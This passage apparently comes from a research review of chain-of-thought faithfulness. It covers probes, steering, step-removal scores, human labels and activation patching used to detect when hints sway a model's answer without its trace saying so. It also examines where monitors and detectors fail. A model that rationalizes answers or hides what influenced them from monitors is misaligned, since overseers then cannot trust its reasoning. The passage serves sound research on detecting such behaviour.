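In a preliminary test, the probes predicted the hinted option from the activations at the last token of the trace. For Qwen and Gemma, they were more than 86% accurate in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama was lower but still well above guessing.

Accuracy was also high for responses that did not follow the hint, so decoding the hinted option doesn't show that the model used it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that linear probes in general test whether information is represented, regardless of whether the model uses it for its prediction. A model can be expected to represent a hint it doesn't use, because the hint is in the prompt and the model has to represent it even to reject it.

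For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether probes could recover the hinted option at different points in the trace. At layer 20, accuracy was 99% at the start, about chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer. The drop may instead occur because a single probe has to handle many kinds of token at the midpoint, such as a comma, a number or part of a name, whereas the first and last tokens have similar surroundings in every trace. Low accuracy in the middle also doesn't show that the hint was inactive there, since the model can still draw on the prompt at any token. The U-shaped accuracy curve is therefore compatible with the transplant curves of Macar and colleagues, which rise through the middle of the trace.

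The range of 0.65 to 0.82 applies to separating motivated responses from all others. To compare the probes with a monitor, Mirtaheri and Belkin used a narrower task, separating motivated from aligned responses, both of which end at the hinted option. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the hinted prompt, the trace, the final answer and a description of the hint, and scored whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes applied before the trace did about as well as the monitor. Probes applied after the trace did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

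This comparison favors the probes. They were trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled questions with the same model and the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only its instructions. The filter had also removed most traces that mention the hint, which are the easiest to classify by reading. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. A stronger monitor might not help much. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks on which human reviewers and frontier models with optimized prompts frequently did no better than chance, but those tasks are meant to be ones where reading the trace fails.

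### What agreement with the training labels means

The flip test sometimes labels a response motivated when the answer flipped by accident, and the probe is trained on these wrong labels. Accidental flips are most common on questions where the model is nearly split between options, and the activations may well reflect this. The probe can then learn to predict accidental flips too, whereas purely random labeling errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of examples. Since the test set contains the same kind of mislabeled flips, predicting them raises the AUROC.

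For a detector with a yes-or-no output, the AUROC is (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2, where *t* is the share of positive cases it flags and *f* is the share of negative cases it flags. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of the responses labeled motivated are accidents, and that the hint influenced 5% of the other responses without causing a flip. A perfect detector of the hint's influence would flag 80% of the responses labeled motivated and 5% of the others, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.875. A probe that reproduced every label would score 1 despite being wrong about all of the accidents.

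The probes show that activations predict flips on questions outside their training data. If the activations contained no information about flips, the AUROC would be about 0.5. However, this doesn't show that the hint caused the flips. Repeated runs without the hint would be better evidence of whether it did.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, train a hint probe on a different label. A response counts as influenced if the hint shifts the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set threshold, even if the model's answer stays the same. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the hint. A separate judge, Qwen3-32B, decides whether the trace reveals that the model relied on the hint. The table gives the results as percentages of responses and the kappa calculated from them.

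| Model | Probe and trace both indicate use | Probe only | Trace only | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 | 0.23 |

The low kappas could occur even if both measures are accurate, since a model that uses hints without crediting them in its trace should produce many probe-only cases. The trace-only cases are harder to explain. The trace credits the hint in 12.7% of Qwen responses, and in most of these (9.0% of all responses) the probe detects no influence. Some of these traces may credit a hint that had no effect, or the probe may be wrong. Across the paper's three tasks, the probes get 83% to 91% of held-out labels right, so their errors could account for all the trace-only cases, but only if most of the errors fell on these traces.

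Hong and colleagues also train models to make their traces agree with the probes, and report that the gains carry over to other indicators. For hints, the other indicator is the flip test, which provides only weak confirmation. Both indicators compare the same hinted and unhinted prompts, and an unstable answer to a question can make both wrong. If the probe wrongly detects a hint's influence, the training rewards the model for saying it used a hint that had no effect.

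### Difficulty and confidence as rival explanations

Models tend to give up answers more readily when they are unsure of them, so a probe could predict when a hint will change the answer by recognizing hard questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, all have four options, and the experimenter hints at each option in turn. Suppose also that when the hint contradicts the model's own answer, the model follows it 20% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Across the four hints, an easy question then yields an average of 0.6 motivated responses and 3.4 others, and a hard question yields 1.8 and 2.2.

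A score based only on whether the question is hard would flag 1.8 of every 2.4 motivated responses (75%) and 2.2 of every 5.6 others (39%). Its AUROC would be 0.68, within the range Mirtaheri and Belkin report, even though it contains no information about the hint. If the score also used whether the hint matches the model's own answer, in which case the model cannot switch, the AUROC would rise to 0.81.

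Difficulty is less useful for separating motivated from aligned responses, but a detector can use correctness instead. Suppose the model answers 70% of the questions correctly without a hint, and follows correct and incorrect hints equally often. Then 70% of the aligned responses are correct. Only 10% of the motivated responses are correct, because switching to the hinted option gives the correct answer only if the model was wrong without the hint, as it was on 30% of the questions, and the hint names the correct one of the three remaining options. A detector that used only the correctness of the final answer would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.80.

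Probes can detect such signals. Cencerrado and colleagues, cited by Mirtaheri and Belkin, predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a model's intermediate answers are correct, and used it to stop the reasoning early. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) looks for information about correctness across layers and token positions, in both successful and failed attempts at a search problem.

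Mirtaheri and Belkin report no baseline for difficulty or confidence. They also leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features play a causal role. Because their design includes a hint at every option for each question, one can easily compare the probe's scores for hints that the model followed and hints that it resisted within a single question. The question's difficulty can't explain a difference between these scores. The model may still find some hinted options more plausible than others, so the comparison should also match cases on how often the model picks the hinted option in repeated unhinted runs. If the probe can't distinguish followed hints from resisted ones among matched cases, it was probably detecting the model's uncertainty.

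A placebo hint would also help, because it gives the model no option to follow, so a high probe score must come from something other than following a hint. A baseline that uses only the question is a simpler check. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) removes the hint text before reading the activations, and keeps a hinted trace only if the hint moved the model from a wrong answer to the correct one. Its probes can't read the hint directly from the prompt, but they might still identify the hinted traces from the difficulty of the questions.

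A warning based on difficulty can still help flag risky responses early, but it doesn't show that the probe and the flip test have both detected the hint's influence.

### Steering along probe directions

Researchers can test whether a model uses decodable information by changing the activations. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave this to future work. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, tries it for answers that involve no hint. They gave yes/no questions to five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. At the last token before the trace, they subtracted the average activation of runs that later ended in "no" from that of runs that later ended in "yes":

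$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social behavior, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. It makes sense that the signal is weak before the trace on logical deduction, since that is where writing a trace improves accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then added multiples of *w* at every token the model generated. As a control, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to *w*. Yes/no questions need this control because a damaged model that guesses will change half of its answers, and strong random pushes approached that rate. Steering along *w* changed more answers than the control for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes changed fewer answers. In one sports example, a model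 steered toward "yes" supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

Part of this effect may come from the steering acting directly on the final answer, since it continued through the tokens that state the answer. Cox and colleagues point out that one could stop the steering just before the answer. Their results also show that an answer that can be decoded before the trace can still change. On the anachronism questions, replacing the trace with dots changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, but replacing it with a version with a planted mistake changed 52% to 78%.

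In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, steering along the probe's direction had barely more effect than steering along random directions. The probe was also much weaker than in the other models on three of the four tasks. On anachronisms, its AUROC was above 0.9 but steering still failed, so the answer was decodable, but there is no evidence that the model used the probe's direction to reach it. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text of the trace. Their method may also be too weak for such models. The result contrasts with the tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, in which QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B mostly favored the hinted answer from the start. However, those were different models, and a hint gives a model an answer before it starts reasoning.

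Steering can also target disclosure. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, report linear directions for faithfulness in the middle and late layers of reasoning models. Steering along them recovered up to 46% of monitorability, with side effects below 5%. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried similar steering on three models, and only the largest, Gemma-3 12B, reliably mentioned cues more often. Its rate of mentioning them rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and 7 on GPQA.

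Recovery rates like the 46% count only traces that were unfaithful before steering, so they can be much higher than the net change. In one GPQA test of Gemma-3 12B, 20% of all traces began to mention the cue under steering and 12% stopped, a net gain of only 8 points. About 53% of traces had not mentioned the cue before steering, so the recovery rate would be roughly 38%. Occhipinti and colleagues report low side effects, so this difference probably doesn't explain their result, but it makes the two studies hard to compare.

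Among Gemma-3 12B's cue-following answers on MMLU, steering cut the share whose trace doesn't mention the cue from 31% to 5%. It barely changed how often the model followed the cue (32% before, 35% after). But 89% of the steered traces mention the cue, so more than half of all steered traces mention it and then end at another answer. The judge only checked for a mention, so the drop doesn't show that the model now explains what influenced its answer.

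Nguyen and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a trace would mention the cue. Across the four GPQA cues, the probes' AUROC was unrelated to the effect of steering in all three models. The probes may have been too inaccurate to show a relation. They separated the training examples perfectly, but their AUROC on new GPQA questions was only 0.61 to 0.70, and this range is optimistic because the researchers chose the layer with the best test result.

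## Step-removal scores, probes and human labels on the same traces

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested their probes on flip labels. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (July 2026), Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi instead use labels from two people who read each trace and decided whether it was faithful. They compare these labels with a step-removal score, probes and an LLM judge. The judge agrees with the human labels fairly well and the probes agree weakly. The step-removal score does worse than chance at ranking traces by faithfulness.

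### How two readers decided what is unfaithful

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio, from the test set Humanity's Last Exam). The prompts contain no planted hints, so the labels do not measure the influence of a cue.

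Two experts read the question, the trace and the final answer. Their instructions were to accept a trace with mistakes if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning, and to reject after-the-fact justification, gaps and contradictions. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so the experts relied on eight signs in the text. Four suggest that the model justified an answer it had already chosen, for example by arguing at length for one option and barely discussing the rest. The other four are breaks in the argument, most often a skipped step.

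These signs are hard to apply. One TruthfulQA question asks what "coma" originally stood for. According to the trace, the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and has kept its meaning, so it never stood for anything, which is the correct option. The annotators called this unfaithful because the trace reverses its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it's hard to see which earlier reasoning they mean. In a LogiQA example, the trace emphasizes the need for better regulation of public ceremonies, and the chosen option is about promoting traditional culture. That choice doesn't follow from the reasoning, but a trace can contain a bad inference and still show how the model reached its answer. The labels therefore seem to partly measure the quality of the argument, although the instructions warn against this.

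The annotators worked separately, then discussed their disagreements, cross-checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Shen and colleagues report a final kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the domain. This shows that two people could reach a consensus, but not how often they would agree without talking to each other.

### Wrong answers attract unfaithful labels

Angdembay and colleagues analyze 1,303 labeled traces from the benchmark's public release:

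| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |

In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) end at a wrong answer. The counts in the benchmark's paper give 204 of 389 (52%). The number of unfaithful traces with correct answers fell from 185 in the paper to 107 in the release. The repository's documentation also had the codes for correct and wrong answers reversed until the maintainers fixed it in July 2026, so an analysis that relied on the earlier documentation would have swapped the counts for correct and wrong answers.

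Because of this concentration, the labels can be predicted fairly well without looking at the reasoning. On the 633 Llama and Qwen traces that have step-removal scores, using a wrong answer as the sign of unfaithfulness gives an AUROC of 0.696. This isn't a practical detector, since no deployed monitor has the answer key. But any signal that partly tracks correctness will look like a faithfulness detector on this benchmark.

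Models may rationalize more when they are wrong, or the annotators may have judged wrong answers more harshly. The instruction sheet doesn't list the correct answer, but experts could often work it out, and Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators knew it. They reply that their main results also hold under the benchmark's separate yes/no label, but this doesn't help much because the same two people produced both labels. Comparing correct answers only with correct ones, and wrong answers only with wrong ones, is a better safeguard because correctness then can't separate the two groups.

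### A step-removal score that points the wrong way

The benchmark's step-removal score averages the effect of deleting each step in turn. If the trace has *T* steps and *a*\* is the answer the model gave, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|\,P(a^* \mid \text{trace}) - P(a^* \mid \text{trace without step } i)\,\right|$$

A high score means that the answer depends on many of the written steps, which supposedly makes the trace faithful. In the earlier example, deleting the Hohokam sentence lowered the probability of (B) from 0.9 to 0.4. If the trace has nine other steps, and deleting any one of them changes the probability by 0.02, then *S* = (0.5 + 0.18) / 10 = 0.068. A long trace with one decisive step therefore gets a low score. Because the score uses absolute values, a step that lowers the probability of the answer also counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

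The score has an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), so in a random pair of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the unfaithful one scores higher about 65% of the time. The table splits this result by correctness and adds other signals on the same 633 traces. Prefix instability is the average change in the model's answer probabilities from one step to the next. Unsupported steps is the number of steps that a small language model judges not to follow from the question and the earlier steps.

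| Signal, in its intended direction | All traces | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Prefix instability | 0.374 | 0.519 | 0.341 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |

Only the judge is clearly above chance on wrong answers. Counting unsupported steps works on correct answers mainly because longer traces contain more unsupported steps. The fraction of steps that are unsupported is no better than guessing. Trace length explains little of the step-removal result.

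Angdembay and colleagues propose an explanation for the inversion. A model that has actually solved a problem can work out the answer again when one step is missing, so its score is low. When the reasoning is a rationalization, the model can't reach the answer without it, so each deletion undermines the answer and the score is high. On this view, the score measures how strongly the answer depends on the text.

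The first half of this account is well supported. Other studies have found that models can recover an answer from the remaining steps, and *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) notes two papers in which models made errors in intermediate steps and still gave correct answers. The second half is less convincing. If the answer was already fixed before the model wrote its justification, deleting part of that justification shouldn't matter much, which is the reasoning behind the original test. The account works only if the model needs the text to keep giving the rationalized answer. That's plausible when the answer came from a hint that is no longer in the prompt, but these prompts never had a hint.

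Question difficulty could produce the same inversion. On an easy question, the model doesn't need any particular step, and it tends to write a clean trace that annotators accept. On a hard question, it depends more on its written steps and leaves more gaps. Shen and colleagues found unfaithful traces for 18% of easy LogiQA questions and 38% of hard ones. The average scores also fit this explanation. Faithful traces with correct answers average 0.23, and the other three groups average 0.37 (faithful, wrong answer), 0.40 (unfaithful, wrong answer) and 0.41 (unfaithful, correct answer). The authors' account allows this pattern too, since a model with a wrong answer hasn't solved the problem. Comparing faithful and unfaithful traces on the same question would help separate the two explanations.

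The mix of correct and wrong answers also contributes to the AUROC of 0.349. Of the pairs behind that figure, 47% compare a faithful trace that has a correct answer with an unfaithful trace that has a wrong one, and the AUROC for these pairs is 0.300. But they don't fully explain the inversion, which is almost as strong among correct answers alone.

This result may not hold for every model or subject. The benchmark's original paper includes a simpler test that deletes selected steps and checks whether the answer changes. For Llama and Qwen, the kappa between this test and the human labels is negative in five of eight combinations of model and question set, but it reaches 0.28 for Llama on algebra. For the two closed models, it ranges from −0.16 to 0.46. These results use the earlier labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.349 figure.

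*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite of an inversion. On the same benchmark, its "answer tracing" baseline is above chance in seven of eight combinations, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.79. The baseline follows Lewis-Lim and colleagues' method of tracking the answer's probability through the trace, without deleting steps, and runs every trace through Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, regardless of which model wrote it. Its results agree with the inversion if it counts a large change in probability as a sign of unfaithfulness, because reversing a score's direction turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65.

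### The judge and the probe

On all 1,303 traces, the GPT-4o-mini judge has an AUROC of 0.782. It does better on correct answers (0.830) than on wrong ones (0.679). It is the only tested signal based on prompts and text that beats a baseline using only whether the answer is wrong. The first version of the paper was subtitled "Behavioral Detection Fails Where Models Are Wrong", which the revised version narrows to "Metric-Based Detection".

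The judge and the annotators read the same text, and the judge's prompt lists much the same signs, such as after-the-fact justification and steps that don't support the answer. They could agree on what a rationalization looks like without knowing how the model reached its answer, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either is right. The choice of judge also matters. Wang and colleagues used two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose accuracy on the same benchmark, averaged across the two classes, ranged from 44% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%.

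Angdembay and colleagues fed the finished traces back into Llama and Qwen and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. To save memory, they ran both models in 4-bit form, which stores each parameter with less precision. The probes were therefore trained on a compressed model's activations as it processed a finished trace, which may differ from the computation that produced the trace.

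Among wrong answers, Llama's probe separates faithful from unfaithful traces with an AUROC of about 0.67 on held-out data, while Qwen's does not reliably beat chance. Among correct answers, Qwen's probe reaches 0.70. Llama's reaches 0.76, but a permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, doesn't distinguish this from chance. Llama has only 26 unfaithful traces with correct answers and Qwen has 48, so the apparent difference between the models may come from sample size. Probes trained on wrong answers also fail on correct ones, and vice versa. The two kinds of unfaithfulness could differ internally, or the probes could be too noisy to transfer because they were trained on so few cases.

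On Llama's 144 traces with wrong answers, the judge's and the probe's scores are nearly uncorrelated (0.05). Two weak detectors of the same thing would also produce this result, so it doesn't establish that the judge and the probe detect different things. The probe has an AUROC of 0.656 and the judge 0.599. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these correspond to correlations of about 0.27 and 0.17 with the human label. Two detectors that share only their relation to the label should then correlate at about 0.27 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05, as observed. The low correlation does show that their errors are mostly unrelated, so combining them should help. Averaging the two scores raises the AUROC to 0.699, and the gain over the judge alone is statistically significant but could be as small as 0.02.

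Angdembay and colleagues also steered Llama along the probe's direction for wrong answers, using 51 traces. The strongest push toward "unfaithful" changed 22% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. An equally strong push the opposite way changed 16%, compared with 20% for a random direction. They treat this as weak evidence that the model uses the probe's direction, which seems right.

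Two detectors trained on the same human labels are more elaborate. Wang and colleagues translate the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and train a classifier on how these words change along the trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds one graph from the model's internal features and another from its representations of the written sentences, and treats a larger difference between them as a sign of a less faithful trace. This method classifies 69% to 78% of Llama's traces correctly, depending on the question set.

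The main results of both studies are hard to interpret because they pool correct and wrong answers. The full version of Wang and colleagues' detector, applied with Qwen3, has a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces) of 0.72, averaged over the four question sets. Knowing only whether the answer is wrong gives about 0.70 on the whole benchmark, since balanced accuracy equals AUROC for a yes-or-no signal. The comparison is rough because the first figure is averaged over question sets and the second is pooled, but much of the detector's success could come from recognizing wrong answers.

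### Hinted traces without human labels

To get labels that don't depend on annotators, Angdembay and colleagues built a test set with hints. They gave Llama and Qwen the test problems from AQuA and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. If the model solved a problem, they labeled its trace genuine. If it failed, they asked again and added that the user thinks the answer is *a*\*, the correct one, but isn't sure. They labeled the new trace hint-induced if the model then gave the correct answer without mentioning the hint. Llama produced 185 hint-induced traces and 428 genuine ones, and Qwen produced 70 hint-induced traces and 464 genuine ones.

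All the traces in this set end at correct answers, and the step-removal score is still inverted. On the AQuA part, its AUROC is 0.389 for Llama (95% confidence interval 0.301 to 0.481) and 0.251 for Qwen (0.166 to 0.350). With a second hint, that the answer key lists *a*\*, the AUROC is 0.390 for Llama and 0.270 for Qwen. The benchmark's release doesn't include the code for the score, so scoring new traces requires reimplementing it. On 30 benchmark traces, the reimplemented scores correlated at 0.71 with the stored ones.

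Problem difficulty could still explain this result, because the two classes of trace come from different questions. The genuine traces come from problems the model solved at the first attempt, where deleting a step should matter little, while the hint-induced traces come from problems it first got wrong. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this. They say the test confirms their account of the score, but they don't claim it is fully independent evidence against using the score to measure faithfulness.

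The different question pools affect the probes too, so the paper reports several baselines. All of them try to separate hint-induced from genuine traces:

| Predictor | Llama AUROC | Qwen AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question and the trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features of the trace | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |

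The question-only probe does not use the trace, so it can only pick up differences between the two question pools. The full probe beats the best baseline by about 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Only this margin could reflect something specific to hint-driven reasoning, though it could also come from the model's confidence in its answer.

### When a second attempt solves the problem anyway

The models' outputs were partly random (temperature 0.7), so one failure doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. Angdembay and colleagues reran Llama once without the hint on each of its 185 flipped problems, and it solved 59% of them.

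The earlier formula for the share of flips due to the hint, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, gives at most 1 − *p*₀, because *p*₁ is at most 1. In the fresh samples, *p*₀, the chance of success without the hint, averages about 0.59. So the hint accounts for at most about 41% of the 185 flips, and about 109 or more would have happened without it. The hint's share could be higher only if hints sometimes also made the model miss the correct answer.

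This undermines the label for single traces. Given these numbers, most of Llama's hint-induced class may consist of ordinary successful second attempts. The step-removal score and the probes would then mainly compare problems the model solves reliably with problems it solves only sometimes.

Angdembay and colleagues note that the label records an observed difference between two samples and doesn't establish that the model couldn't solve the problem. They also define a strict subset of problems that the model got wrong in two further attempts without the hint, which leaves 47 of Llama's 185 problems and 20 of Qwen's 70. The probes do better on this subset, with AUROCs of 0.818 and 0.837, which the authors take as a sign of cleaner labels. But the subset also contains harder problems, which differ more from the genuine ones, so difficulty could also explain the improvement.

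Even the strict subset probably contains accidental flips. Llama failed 41% of its flipped problems on one fresh attempt and 25% on two in a row, so after one failure it still solved the problem on the next attempt about 38% of the time. Sampling each problem at least 20 times without the hint would identify those the model almost never solves. A fair comparison would also need genuine traces from problems of similar difficulty.

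### From constructed cases to human labels

Researchers use constructed cases because human labels are scarce, so it matters whether a detector trained on constructed cases works on human-labeled ones. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the hint set and applied them unchanged to the human-labeled traces. They did the same with "instructed rationalizations", for which they told the model the correct answer and asked for convincing steps leading to it. They compared these rationalizations with the model's own correct solutions to the same problems, so the question pools match. Probes can distinguish the two kinds of trace in all seven models tested, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81.

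The table gives the AUROC on the human labels, averaged over all layers to avoid picking one that scored well by chance. The *p*-values come from permutation tests.

| Training traces | Human-labeled traces | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, math problems | Wrong answers | 0.616 (*p* = 0.017) | 0.484 (*p* = 0.74) |
| Hints, math problems | Correct answers | 0.555 (*p* = 0.11) | 0.425 (*p* = 0.93) |
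| Hints, LogiQA | Wrong answers | Not significant | 0.553 (*p* = 0.046) |
| Instructed rationalizations | Wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | Not reported |
| Instructed rationalizations | Correct answers | 0.557 (*p* = 0.12) | 0.517 (*p* = 0.37) |

The instructed rationalizations show no significant transfer. A model that openly follows an instruction to justify an answer may be in a different state from one that rationalizes unprompted. Instructed rationalizations are easy to produce and classify, but a detector could score well on them and still miss unprompted ones.

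The probe's transfer from math hints to Llama's wrong answers is the strongest positive result. This test and its Qwen counterpart were planned in advance, and the result remains significant after correction for both tests (*p* = 0.034). A probe trained on the questions alone doesn't transfer (0.413), and neither does a text classifier (0.476), so the original probe is unlikely to be recognizing only hard questions. It could still be detecting how uncertain the model's answer was after reasoning, which may also affect how convincing the trace looks to an annotator.

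If accidental flips caused the transfer, it should weaken on the strict subset. It hardly weakens, averaging 0.596, but with only 47 hint-induced traces left, the result is no longer significant (*p* = 0.078). Oddly, the probe trained on traces with correct answers works on wrong answers but not on correct ones. The difference between 0.616 and 0.555 is small, though, and the correct-answer test again depends on Llama's 26 unfaithful cases.

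When the probe is trained on LogiQA hints, the pattern reverses, and it transfers in Qwen but not in Llama. This result is exploratory, and its *p*-value of 0.046 isn't corrected for testing on three groups of traces. An AUROC of 0.553 would also be of little use for judging a single trace.

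## Activation patching and attribution in search of where a hint acts

Activation patching is meant to locate the hint's influence inside the model, whereas human readers and probes can classify a trace without locating it. Li and colleagues tried seven patching tests on answers that a professor hint had changed, and none isolated a compact site. They also compared patching with verbalization on the same 30 traces and found a correlation of 0.006, but the comparison was too weak to show whether the two measures agree.

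### From 398 questions to 48 cases

Li and colleagues took 398 questions from MMLU and GPQA and wrote four variants of each. The clean variant has no cue. In the authority variant, a Stanford professor of the relevant subject backs a wrong option. The sycophancy variant presents the same option as the user's belief, and the position variant adds no text but moves a wrong option to (A). Their main model was DeepSeek-14B, the distilled model Macar and colleagues used for their transplants.

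The authority hint had the largest effect. The model chose the professor's option on 112 questions, which Li and colleagues call "hint-changed". The name is misleading for 64 of these, because the model didn't answer the clean variant correctly either and may have chosen the same wrong option there. The other 48 form the strict set, in which the model answers correctly without the hint and switches to the hinted option with it. One of them asks about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem. Without a hint, the model correctly chose pilgrimages to religious centers. It switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when a professor endorsed that option, but not when the user suggested it.

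The strict rule doesn't remove accidental flips, so the hint may not have influenced some of the 48 answers, in which case there is no site to find for them.

### Seven patching tests

In each test, Li and colleagues patch activations from the clean run into the hinted run and calculate the restoration score *R* introduced earlier, the share of the correct option's lost margin over the hinted option that patching restores. They clip *R* to between 0 and 1, then subtract the average *R* of the controls, questions on which the model kept its correct answer despite the hint. The subtraction is necessary because some sites matter for any answer, and patching them would restore some of the margin in both groups.

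| Test | What it checks | Changed cases minus controls |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Whether patching restores more in changed cases than in similar unchanged ones | Not positive |
| Answer position | Whether the position of the hinted option explains the effect | Not positive |
| Post-reasoning | The same comparison after the trace | Not positive |
| Cross-fit layers | Whether layers chosen on some cases work on others | Not positive |
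| Scan | Which of many layers and tokens separate the two groups | Positive |
| Selected sites | Whether the scan's best sites work when patched together | Negative |
| Held-out test | Whether sites chosen on some changed cases work on others | Negative |

The scan covered six layers and the last 24 token positions, or 144 sites, in 33 changed cases and 33 controls. With so many sites, some will appear to matter by chance. If no site mattered and all 144 were independent, the best one would lie about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. Neighboring sites aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but a site chosen this way still needs confirmation on other cases. The sites chosen from the scan failed both follow-up tests.

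These tests could easily miss an influence spread over many sites. The scan also looked only at the last tokens before the answer. If a hint acted while the model was writing, most of its effect may already have been in the words of the trace by then, as the gradual curves of Macar and colleagues suggest. Later parts of a model can also compensate for a patch, which is known as the Hydra effect. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) mentions this effect as a reason why simple patching can hide a component's importance.

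### Small denominators and clipping

The restoration score has another problem, which affects the controls most. It divides by the difference that the hint made to the margin. That difference is usually large if the hint changed the answer, but it can be tiny if the hint failed. Suppose a patch has these effects (the numbers are invented):

| | Clean margin | Hinted margin | Patched margin | Rise in margin | *R* |
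|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed case | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5 |
| Control | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0 |

The patch moves the changed case ten times as far as the control, yet the contrast is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.

Clipping makes this worse. Suppose a patch only moves the margin up or down by 0.3 at random. In the control above, the score is then 1.5 or −1.5, which averages to 0, but clipping changes these scores to 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. In the changed case, the same noise gives a clipped average of about 0.04. A patch with no systematic effect would therefore produce a contrast of about −0.46.

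The difference can also be negative if the hint raised the correct option's lead. A positive score then means that the patch lowered that lead. Li and colleagues point out most of these problems and warn against reading a negative contrast as evidence of a weaker mechanism in the changed cases. The seven tests failed to find a compact site, but they're poor evidence that none exists. Reporting the change in margin next to *R* would help. Sun and colleagues avoid the denominator by measuring how much a patch raises the probability of the correct option.

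### Verbalization and restoration on thirty traces

For the comparison with verbalization, Li and colleagues kept only cases in which initial patching gave an *R* of at least 0.5. For changed cases, *R* also had to exceed the values from patches at random layers and in random directions by at least 0.05. This left 11 of the 48 changed cases and 21 of the 136 controls. GPT-5.4 labeled whether each trace acknowledged the professor. Excluding two ambiguous labels left nine changed cases and 21 controls. Of these traces, 73% acknowledged the cue.

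| Traces | Number | Correlation | *p* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0.006 | 0.974 | −0.36 to 0.37 |
| Changed cases | 9 | 0.577 | 0.104 | −0.14 to 0.90 |

The intervals are rough calculations from the sample sizes. For all the traces together, the data are consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction. For the changed cases, they are consistent with anything from a slight negative correlation to a very strong positive one. The estimate for the controls was negative, so the near-zero correlation for all the traces comes partly from combining groups whose correlations have opposite signs.

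Selecting on restoration makes a real relation harder to detect. If *R* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over all cases and has a correlation of 0.5 with verbalization, keeping only the cases with *R* above 0.5 lowers the expected correlation to about 0.28. With 30 traces, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably miss it.

The pooled figure also depends mostly on the 21 controls among the 30 traces, where the model kept its own answer and so had no switch to disclose. The labeling instructions count "The professor's suggestion points to B" as verbalization, although a trace could contain this sentence and then reject B.

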